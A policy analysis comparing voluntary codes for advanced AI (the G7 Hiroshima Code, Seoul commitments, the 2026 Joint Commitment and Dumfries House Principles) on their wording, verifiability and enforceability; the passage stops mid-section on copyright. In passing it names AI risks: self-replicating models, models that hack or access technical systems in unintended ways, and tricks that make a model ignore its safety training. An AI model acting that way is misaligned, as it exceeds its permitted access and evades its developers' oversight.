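# Voluntary international codes of conduct for advanced AI: content, enforceability and liability

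## Voluntary codes for advanced AI and the terms needed to discuss them

A voluntary international code of conduct for advanced AI is a list of practices that governments agree on and ask AI developers to follow but do not write into law. The central example is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code), dated 30 October 2023. The G7, or Group of Seven, is an informal forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the European Union also takes part. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, publicly reporting what they can and cannot do, and protecting them against theft.

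The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima Code for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". In practice these are mostly companies, though universities, civil society groups and public bodies may also endorse it. The G7 set no threshold for "most advanced". In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) think the drafters probably left the term loose so that it would still apply as the technology changed.

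A company endorses the code by saying publicly that it supports the code and will apply it. It does not ratify anything or sign a contract with a government, and it risks no penalty under the code if it later changes its mind. The G7's digital and technology ministers (2023) planned a website listing the organisations that commit to the code. Since February 2025, companies have also been able to publish their answers to a questionnaire run by the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies). The G7 presented the code as a stopgap, saying developers should follow its actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

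### Soft law and a skipped test

Lawyers call such documents soft law, meaning written norms that aim to guide conduct but are not legally binding in themselves. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that nothing in a soft-law document guarantees that anyone will follow it. Yet companies may adopt it in anticipation of later regulation, businesses may refer to it in their contracts, and courts may take it into account when they decide who is liable for a harm. A company that makes a voluntary commitment may therefore still face legal consequences for breaking it.

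An example helps separate the possible consequences. Suppose a company promises to test its next model before release. Such a promise is realistic. In the first action of the Hiroshima Code, the G7 asks for internal and independent external testing, particularly before a system goes on the market. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) for all major public releases of the models it covered. Now suppose the company skips the test as the launch date approaches, and a customer who relies on the model is harmed by a flaw that the test would have caught.

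A promise is enforceable if someone can force the company to keep it or penalise the company for breaking it. Under the Hiroshima Code alone, nobody could have compelled the company to run the test, because the text contains no penalty and gives no regulator or court a role. Someone could have done so if the company had also written the promise into a contract with the customer, or if a statute had required the test, as the EU AI Act does for the most capable models.

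Finding out whether a company has followed a code depends on monitoring and verification, which people often confuse. Monitoring means collecting information on whether companies follow the code, including their own reports. Verification means checking that information against evidence the company does not control. If a company skips a test but states in a questionnaire that it tests all its models before release, monitoring has taken place but the skipped test is still hidden. It would come out if someone asked the outside laboratory that was supposed to do the testing, and the laboratory's records showed that it never got access to the model. In the Hiroshima Code, the G7 undertook to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" but made no such undertaking about verification.

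Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. The Hiroshima Code has no provision on it, so a customer seeking compensation would have to rely on the ordinary law of contract, negligence or defective products in whatever country hears the case. That law applies whether or not the company endorsed a code, but a company's failure to follow a code it endorsed may still be useful evidence. In a negligence case, a court asks how much caution a reasonable company would have shown (the standard of care), and a code that many developers have endorsed can help it decide.

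These answers can differ. A regulator with the power to fine could punish a company for skipping a test even if nobody was hurt. A company can owe damages without having promised anything. An auditor can prove that a test never happened but have nobody to report to who can act on it. So a critic who calls a code toothless may be right that it can't be enforced but wrong to conclude that a company can ignore it without legal risk.

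### The main instruments

There are six main voluntary codes for advanced AI. None is legally binding in itself, but they differ considerably in who wrote them and in what, if anything, a company did to adopt them.

- 2019, updated in 2024: the OECD AI Principles. The OECD's member governments adopted them as a recommendation, addressed to governments and to everyone who builds or uses AI. They are much broader than the later codes, and the G7 wrote the Hiroshima Code to build on them.
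- 21 July 2023: the White House voluntary commitments. The US government announced eight promises by seven companies, which Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more firms joined that September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, according to the Longterm Wiki. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.
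- 30 October 2023: the Hiroshima Code. The G7 governments wrote it for any organisation developing the most advanced AI, in any country, and described it as "voluntary guidance".
- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies made them at the AI Seoul Summit, which, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Economic Diplomacy* records, South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted together. Four more companies joined later. These are voluntary promises by the companies about their own conduct.
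- 29 September 2026: the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this one-page document at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits, within a self-regulatory framework.
- 4 December 2026: the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that convenes policy discussions, published ten principles for human-centred AI after King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September. They address anyone making choices about AI, and they have no legal force.

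Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that President Trump published the Joint Commitment as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", where "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. Courts cannot enforce a commitment that is only "morally binding", the phrase in Duball's headline, though breaking one can damage a company's reputation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the document in many respects and treats it as a voluntary step towards a standard of self-regulation.

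The Dumfries House Principles are the weakest promise of the six. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those who helped draw them up. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names contributors and no signatories, and the foundation says it does not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". An OpenAI executive "welcomed" the principles in the same announcement, which is not a commitment to follow them. A company that later acted against one of the ten principles could fairly say that it had never promised to follow it.

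Three of these instruments are fully international. Governments jointly adopted the OECD Principles and the Hiroshima Code, and companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit that two governments hosted. The Dumfries House Principles are international in ambition, but a private foundation issued them and the companies that contributed are largely American. The 2023 White House commitments and the Joint Commitment are American documents.

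The American documents are relevant here because the same companies keep signing such commitments. Five of the six signatories of the Joint Commitment had already joined the White House commitments in 2023 (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in July, Nvidia in September), and only xAI had not. A large developer may therefore have made much the same promise several times, to different audiences and in slightly different words. If it skipped one test, it could violate more than one of those promises without breaking any law.

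### How the Hiroshima Code came about

The code is named after the G7 summit that Japan hosted in Hiroshima in May 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. In their communiqué of 20 May, the leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" to discuss generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, by the end of the year. The discussions were to take place through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The passage, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reproduced in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), contains no request for a code.

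In July, when the White House published voluntary commitments from AI companies, it also announced that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". On 7 September the G7's digital and technology ministers committed to drafting one, called it one of the most urgent priorities for global society, and attached ten draft principles. They let each jurisdiction apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments or a mixture. This flexibility mattered because the group's members included the EU, which was negotiating its binding AI Act, and the United States, which had just secured the companies' voluntary commitments.

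The American text clearly influenced the international one. Each of the eight White House commitments has a recognisable counterpart among the ten draft principles, which added risk management policies and technical standards. Some details in the finished code match word for word. For instance, both documents call for "a robust insider threat detection program" and suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses. The overlap probably helps explain how seven governments and the EU agreed on a code in little more than five months. It also means that several of the largest developers had already accepted much of the substance before the G7 asked them to.

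Between September and October the list grew from 10 items to 11. The new item covers the data that goes into a model, personal data and intellectual property, subjects that the ministers had said in September they were still considering. On 30 October, in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles, which amounts to the 11 headings, and the Hiroshima Code, which sets out under the same headings what developers should do. They called on developers to commit to the code. The United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later.

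The leaders also asked for a wider package by the end of the year, and on 1 December the G7's ministers endorsed it as the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts:

1. an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI;
2. the guiding principles, now extended to everyone who builds, deploys or uses advanced AI, with a twelfth principle on responsible use;
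3. the Hiroshima Code;
4. joint projects, for example on countering disinformation.

The ministers called the result "the first successful international framework" of its kind, though no one had yet had time to apply the code. Their work plan included the website listing committed organisations, a proposal for monitoring tools, and outreach to governments outside the G7. The leaders added their support in a statement of 6 December, which Digital Policy Alert summarises.

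### The Friends Group

The outreach produced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, launched at an OECD meeting on 2 May 2024. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and the EU, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. People still often quote that figure, but the ministry's list dated August 2026 contains 69 countries and the EU, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt and Kazakhstan. China is not on the list, although it signed the Bletchley Park summit declaration.

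Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. Joining does not commit a country to passing a law, or its companies to anything. At its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, the group adopted an action plan for the coming year, to be carried out "on a voluntary basis" (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). According to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), 34 of the group's 66 members at the time took part.

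The group's growth is therefore good evidence that many governments find the Hiroshima approach acceptable, but weak evidence about what developers do. Most companies building advanced AI are based in G7 countries, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa observe, so a new member seldom brings in a major developer.

Companies and other organisations have a separate body, the Partners Community. It began in February 2025 with 16 members, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which is itself a member. By November 2026 the ministry listed more than 50 members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list did not include Meta, Nvidia or xAI, which had signed the Joint Commitment in Washington in September 2026. Partners support the work of the Friends Group and encourage developers to report on what they do. Joining does not in itself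 commit a company to the 11 actions.

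## What the codes ask on risk and security, and how firmly they ask it

Seven of the Hiroshima Code's 11 actions concern risk, security and the wider good: testing (action 1), monitoring after release (2), governance policies (5), security (6), safety research (8), benefit to society (9) and technical standards (10). The other four cover disclosure, information sharing, content labelling and data. The G7 gave each action an imperative heading, such as "Invest in and implement robust security controls", but explained it underneath in milder language, so the headings alone make the code seem firmer than it is.

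### Testing before release

To follow action 1, a company would have to look for risks throughout a system's life and reduce the ones it finds. Its own staff and independent outsiders would test the system, using a combination of methods such as red-teaming. The company would also keep records of its datasets, processes and decisions so that someone could later trace how the system was built. The operative verb is "should". For example, testing "should take place in secure environments" and at several checkpoints, particularly before release.

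The G7 named seven kinds of risk for companies to consider when they design these tests:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for instance a system that makes it easier for a non-state group to design or acquire a weapon;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (the G7 added that these abilities can also help defenders, so a company might properly include them);
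- risks to health and safety, including those that arise when systems interact, use tools, control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that make copies of themselves ("self-replicating") or train other models;
- risks to society, communities and individuals, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
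- a chain reaction from a single event, with effects on "up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community.

The list ranges from nuclear weapons to biased outputs, and the G7 did not rank the risks. In the sentence introducing the list, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". "Commit" is a strong verb, but devoting attention to a risk requires very little. A company that held one serious meeting about biological weapons would have devoted attention to them, even if it then released its model unchanged.

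Action 1 also lacks a clear rule for what happens when a test reveals a serious danger that the company can't fix. The G7 wrote that testing and mitigation should seek to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". In the preamble it went further and said that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This is the closest the code comes to a red line. But the G7 defined neither "unreasonable" nor "substantial", so each company decides for itself whether its systems pose such risks.

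### How the wording changes the demand

One way to measure a clause's firmness is to ask what a critic would have to prove to show that a company had broken it. If a company had promised that it "will test every new model for biological risks before release", the critic would only have to prove that it released one model without this testing.

The G7 code uses "should" rather than "will" for most of what it asks of companies. In technical standards, "shall" by convention marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The code uses "should" even for obeying the law, in its closing sentence, "Organizations should also comply with applicable legal frameworks." Its only "must" applies to states and their human rights obligations. A company that endorses a text saying it should test has accepted that testing is right, but hasn't quite said that it will test. If it then doesn't test, critics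 can accuse it of falling short of a standard it supported, which is a weaker charge than breaking a promise.

If a commitment to test is qualified by "as appropriate", a critic who says a company skipped a test must also prove that the test was appropriate for that particular model. With "where feasible", the critic must show that the company could have done the test given its staff, budget and schedule. The company holds most of the evidence on both points. If companies "are encouraged to" test, the critic has no breach to prove, because testing is only advice.

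These qualifiers are useful because the G7 wanted a code that both a university laboratory and a very large company could endorse, and because some tests are pointless for some systems, such as testing a music generator for knowledge of nerve agents. The G7 also sensibly asked companies to apply all 11 actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". But the company alone judges what is appropriate, and the G7 did not ask it to record its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped a test because the test was pointless or to meet a launch date.

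In the G7 code, organisations "commit" to something only four times, twice in action 1 and twice in action 8. "Commit" is the code's strongest verb, but each time it applies mainly to efforts that a company can hardly fail to make: devoting attention, working with others on mitigation, doing research and investing in tools.

### Monitoring, governance policies and model weights

Action 2 applies after release. A company "should" watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and "take appropriate action" when it finds them. The wording is weaker on the details, where organisations "are encouraged to consider, for example, facilitating" reports of problems by users and outsiders, perhaps through bounties. A company could comply with this by considering a bounty scheme and deciding against it. The G7 likewise only "encouraged" companies to keep appropriate records of reported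 incidents. This leniency is surprising, because those records would be among the first things an investigator wanted after an accident.

Under Action 5, a company would write a risk management policy that sets out how it identifies, assesses, prevents and addresses risks. It would also publish the policy, keep it up to date and train staff in their duties under it. Organisations "should put in place" the necessary mechanisms and "are expected to establish and disclose" their policies. "Are expected to", which the G7 used nowhere else in the code, seems slightly firmer than "should".

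The phrase "where feasible" appears twice in action 5, both times about the processes for dealing with risks across a system's life. It does not qualify the duty to have a policy and disclose it, so an outsider can check at least part of action 5 quite easily by looking for the policy on the company's website. It is much harder to find out whether staff follow the policy.

Action 6 is the firmest of the seven. It deals mainly with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are in effect the model itself. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's supervision and try to strip out its safeguards. A company would have to:

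- store and work with the weights in a secure environment with limited access;
- assess its cybersecurity risks and adopt policies and technical measures to match;
- have a process for managing vulnerabilities, which the G7 called "a commitment";
- review its security measures regularly;
- run a programme to detect threats from insiders.

Action 6 does not contain "as appropriate" or "where feasible", although the G7 did say that cybersecurity should be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The G7 probably left these qualifiers out because companies want this protection anyway. It asked for insider safeguards consistent with those for a company's "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". That standard may be too low, because a company protects a trade secret according to how much its loss would harm the company, and the theft of a dangerous model could do far more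 harm to other people.

### Research, benefit to society and standards

Under action 8, organisations "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" on safety, security and trustworthiness, and to investing in tools that reduce risk. The G7 specified no amount or share of the budget. Its examples of research topics include democratic values, the protection of children, privacy, bias and disinformation, so almost any project that sounds responsible would count. A large developer that employed two people on one of these topics could truthfully say it was conducting research. The heading does say "prioritize", but a company could meet that requirement only if someone specified what the research should take priority over.

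Action 9 has the same weakness. A company "should prioritize responsible stewardship" of AI, support digital literacy and work with civil society on problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education. These aims are worthwhile but have little to do with whether a system is safe. Accepting them also requires almost no change from a company, since most developers already advertise their work in medicine or education.

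Action 10 uses the weakest verb. Organisations "are encouraged" to help develop international technical standards and to use them "where appropriate". Even so, action 10 may matter more than actions 8 and 9. If a standards body agreed on what counts as an adequate test for biological risks, outsiders could compare a company's testing with the standard, and the word "appropriate" in action 1 would have a much clearer meaning.

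### The Seoul commitments

Seven months after the Hiroshima Code, 16 companies made a narrower and firmer set of promises. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists American developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. The companies reaffirmed the eight practices in the 2023 White House commitments, such as red-teaming and protecting unreleased weights. Each also made a new promise to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025.

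In the framework a company goes through four main steps:

1. It assesses the risks of its most capable models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
3. It describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights.
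4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If nothing can bring the risk back down, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. Tests show that its new model gives such help, and still does after the company adds filters. The Seoul commitments would then require the company to withhold the model, while the Hiroshima Code would require it to decide whether the risk was "substantial".

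The commitment uses the verb "will", sets a date and ties a specific finding to a specific consequence. Its weakness is that the company itself picks the threshold, runs the assessment and decides whether its mitigations are good enough. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate". It could therefore set a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it. Publication is a partial remedy. The framework is a public document, and the companies accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so critics can at least point out if one company's threshold is much laxer than another's.

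The companies' promises also have several loopholes. The companies said that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they would publish any changes and their reasons. They did not promise advance notice, so a company could raise a threshold shortly before a release that would have crossed it. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks "if at all", so a company can comply by reporting that no outsiders do.

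The definition of frontier AI leaves a less obvious gap. The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company whose model is some way behind its rivals' could say that the commitments don't apply to it. But a model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't depend on whether a better model exists.

### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

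The signatories of the Joint Commitment of September 2026 concentrated on who should check a company's safety measures. They described "four layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes almost in full:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
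2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the arrangement and receives reports from everyone involved.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. The arrangement is more specific than the Hiroshima Code, in which the G7 asks for independent testing but not for a standing auditor or a board committee. But the list of risks is much shorter, with nothing on bias or disinformation, and there is no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds, so even an auditor who confirmed that a company's monitoring worked perfectly would have no agreed level of danger at which the company should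 hold a model back.

The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, so Free Press Journal went too far in reporting that the agreement "mandates" them. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, discusses this wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published two days after the signing. He says any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a security agreement, because nobody could ever prove such a statement false. For example, a company that never hired an auditor could still truthfully say it believed it should.

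The word "will" occurs only near the end, where the companies make their firmest commitment, that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Martin thinks this commitment may have a purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government to waive antitrust rules so that developers could cooperate on safety, and one could read President Trump's signature as a hint that the authorities would not object to such cooperation.

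*Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that the document also names no auditors. It contains no dates either. But the signatories wrote that it "may make sense" in time to turn the steps into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Duball reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters "this is a start".

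The dates came on 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. (SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
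| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and review compliance |

This is an improvement, because on 1 January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor. But the dates mostly apply to setup, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are meant to monitor models around "critical areas", but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody has yet fully defined these. The White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet. There is no known penalty for missing a date, and Faisal (2026),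 in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, states that the accord has none.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles contain some of the strongest verbs in these documents. According to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), one heading reads "AI must serve human beings and the environment", and another says that human accountability "must hold where stakes are ultimate". Others describe AI as an engine of progress and prudence at the frontier as common sense. Others say that power should not go unaccountable and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". The remaining headings extend the principles to the physical world and cover education, fulfilling work, and the fair sharing of benefits and burdens.

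These headings show that a strong verb doesn't by itself create a specific duty. The subject of "AI must serve human beings" is AI, so the principle requires nothing in particular of any company, official or user, and a critic could never show when a company had broken it. Each principle comes with some "practical implications" that are more concrete. For instance, Thesis9, relying on Politico's account, reports that the text calls for an appeal to a human against the gravest decisions in which AI plays a part, in fields such as health, justice, education and security. An observer could check whether a hospital offers such an appeal, but it would still be unclear whether the hospital or the developer had the duty to offer it.

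News reports disagree on whether companies signed the principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC as saying that "signatories" include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. But *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles carry no list of signatories. That fits the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, which names only contributors. The King's Foundation, which hosted the September summit, published a notice that also thanks contributors and does not mention signing, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026).

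The companies most likely helped to draft the principles but did not sign them, since the organisers' account should be more reliable than a second-hand report. Some companies may well have told the foundation privately that they agreed with the wording. That would explain why journalists wrote that they had "agreed" to the principles, but it would not give outsiders a commitment they could quote.

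### A four-part test

Martin judged the Joint Commitment by a standard from a different field. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, where he was deputy director, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. It can let a risky deal go ahead if the companies accept certain conditions. By law such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. (Martin numbers these as three requirements, with the last two as a pair.)

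An agreement is effective if carrying it out would actually reduce the risk. The other three terms mean roughly what they mean for voluntary codes. Martin found promising ideas in the Joint Commitment but concluded that the signatories had left it to others to create these four conditions. Applied to all four documents, the test gives roughly these results:

| | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable? | Enforceable? |
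|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | Yes, if a company tests thoroughly and acts on the results | In part: outsiders can look for a published policy but cannot measure "attention" | In part, through companies' own answers to the OECD | No |
| Seoul commitments | Depends on the thresholds each company picks | In part: the framework is public, but most of the risk assessment is not | In part, through companies' own public updates | No |
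| Joint Commitment | Probably, if auditors get real access and companies act on what they find | Barely as signed; better since the December dates | In part, through reports to each company's board | No |
| Dumfries House Principles | Hard to say, since they require few definite steps | Hardly | No one has the task | No |

Any voluntary code will fail the enforceability test if we look at the code alone, so failing it tells us little about whether the code is a good one of its kind. The foreign-investment committee can recommend that the president block a deal, so companies accept its conditions to get their deals approved. An AI developer deciding whether to sign a voluntary code needs no such approval and loses nothing definite by refusing. The other three requirements are more useful for comparing voluntary codes, and better drafting can improve a code's results on all three without any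 new law.

Martin's deeper worry is about incentives. He argues that whether developers slow down to make their models safer depends on whether safety failures hurt them more than falling behind. He cites Reuters' report on Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position has strong reasons to prioritize spending that brings in customers. Precise wording makes it harder for a company to give in to this pressure unnoticed, though it does not remove the pressure.

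### Rewriting one clause

Take the clause in action 1 of the Hiroshima Code on the timing of tests. The G7 wrote that testing should "be performed at several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle in particular before deployment". The clause does not say who performs the tests, how many checkpoints are enough, or how anyone would know that the tests had happened. A more precise version might read as follows (the numbers are only illustrative):

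> A company that endorses this code will have each new model, including updated versions of earlier models, tested for the seven risks listed in action 1 before making it generally available outside the company. An independent laboratory will do part of the testing, with at least 20 working days' access to the version the company intends to release. Within 30 days after release, the company will publish the laboratory's name, the dates of its access, which version was tested and a summary of the results.

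The new clause has an actor (the company that endorsed the code), a trigger (the planned release of a new or updated model) and an action (testing for seven risks, partly by an outsider). It also sets one deadline before release and one after, and specifies the evidence. Under the G7's wording, the company that skipped its test as the launch date approached could say that it had tested at several earlier checkpoints and had judged another test inappropriate. Under the new wording, it would have to publish the name of a laboratory. A missing name would be visible after 30 days, and the laboratory could deny a false claim. The promise would be much easier to verify but no easier to enforce, because the clause would still carry no penalty.

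The first drawback of this precision is inflexibility. Twenty working days may be too short for a radically new model and far too long for a small update. A company that discovered a security flaw in a released model would have to wait a month before giving customers the repaired version. The drafters could add exceptions for minor updates and emergencies, but someone would then have to decide what counts as minor, which would restore the company's discretion.

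Making a clause more precise can also narrow it. The G7's phrase "throughout the AI lifecycle" covers, if vaguely, a model that a company uses only internally, while the redraft would not apply to such a model until the company planned to release it. A company might give the laboratory its 20 days but too little access for the tests to find anything. A fixed list of risks also goes out of date. The 2026 Joint Commitment mentions models that break into technical systems in unintended ways, which the G7 had not listed separately in 2023. Under the redraft, nobody would have to test for a new danger like this until the G7 governments agreed to amend the list.

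Fewer organisations would also sign a code with such specific requirements. A university or a small developer might be unable to pay an outside laboratory for every update, and the G7 wanted such organisations to be able to endorse the code. Large companies could afford it, but their lawyers would notice that a dated, public statement is much easier to use against them than a general intention to test "as appropriate". Governments might object as well. The G7 expressly allowed different jurisdictions to implement the actions in their own ways, and agreeing on a number of days would have been harder in the five months of drafting.

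The Seoul commitments and the Joint Commitment are only two cases, but they suggest that developers will commit fairly readily to procedures and dates, and much less readily to a level of risk that someone else has chosen. At Seoul, 16 companies agreed to a publication date and even to a rule for holding models back, but they kept the right to set their own thresholds. In Washington, the six signatories of the Joint Commitment first agreed in September to a text worded mainly with "should". In December they accepted deadlines for hiring auditors and forming teams, which the September text had lacked. This suggests that drafters can add some of the precision later.

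## What the codes say on transparency and intellectual property

The other four actions of the Hiroshima Code deal with what developers tell outsiders (actions 3, 4 and 7) and what they put into their models (action 11). Intellectual property appears in actions 4 and 11 and in two of the actions on security and research. The term sometimes means the developer's own secrets and sometimes other people's work.

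### Transparency reports

Under action 3, a company should publish a transparency report containing "meaningful information" for every new significant release. The G7 listed four things to put in it:

- details of the company's evaluations for risks to safety, security, society and human rights;
- what the system can do, and any serious limitations that affect where people should use it;
- an assessment of the system's effects on safety and society, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy;
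- the results of the red-teaming that the company did to decide whether the system was ready to leave development.

The last item, red-teaming results, is the most revealing, because readers could use it to question the decision to release. But the list follows the words "should include, for example", so a company that left those results out could still say it had followed action 3. The G7 also didn't define a "significant" release, so a company might describe a new model as an update to avoid writing a report.

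The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the first 20 sets of answers to its questionnaire, reports that companies with consumer products publish documents describing their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly in contracts. Only the customer sees a contract, so disclosure by contract falls short of the public reporting in action 3.

The list does not include training data, so a company could cover all four points thoroughly without naming any book, photograph or news article it used. The company should have this information, since under action 1 developers should try to make their datasets traceable, but the G7 did not ask them to publish it.

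### Sharing information and labelling content

Action 4 concerns information that companies share with each other, governments, researchers and civil society. It covers evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Sharing this information could be very useful, because if one developer discovers a trick that makes its model ignore its safety training, its competitors' models may well have the same weakness.

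However, the heading of action 4 calls on companies only to "work towards" reporting incidents, and the G7 did not define an incident, set a deadline or name a body to receive reports. Companies should share the information with public authorities "as appropriate". It would be hard to show that a company that waited a year to report a serious incident had departed from action 4.

Under action 7, developers should help people recognise AI-made content "where technically feasible". They might use watermarks, which are signals hidden in an image or text, or attach provenance data, a record of where a file came from. The record should identify the model or service but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools that let anyone check whether content came from their system. Most of the 20 organisations in the first round of reports told users about AI involvement through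 their policies and product design. However, the OECD found that only larger firms were piloting technical tools such as watermarks, and that adoption was limited.

This kind of label describes a model's output. A novelist who found a suspiciously familiar story online might learn from the label which model wrote it, but not which books the model was trained on.

### Whose intellectual property?

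Action 4 ends with the sentence "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights." Because the passage is about what developers reveal, this mainly protects their own code, designs and methods, though the wording could cover anyone's rights. The safeguards for model weights in action 6 also protect developers' property.

Under action 11, organisations are "encouraged to implement appropriate safeguards" to respect other people's privacy and intellectual property, "including copyright-protected content". Action 8 lists safeguarding intellectual property as one example of a research topic that developers might prioritise, so they could satisfy that clause without changing how they collect data.

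The G7 code therefore says that reporting "should" protect developers' secrets, but only "encourages" developers to respect authors' copyright in training. Action 11 also says that organisations "should" comply with the law, but this gives authors no new protection.

The two kinds of protection also conflict. A developer protects its secrets by disclosing less, but an author can hardly object to a use of her work, or ask for payment, if she can't find out that it happened. Action 4 doesn't say how to weigh these interests, whereas the Seoul signatories at least agreed to compare the commercial harm of disclosure with its benefit to society. Action 4 strictly covers only the reporting it describes, but a developer that wants to keep its training data secret hardly needs to invoke it, because action 11 says only that appropriate measures "could include transparency".

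### A novelist's suspicion

Suppose a novelist thinks a company trained its model on her latest book. The model can describe a minor subplot and imitate her style, but this is weak evidence, because the model might have learned the details from reviews and fan sites.

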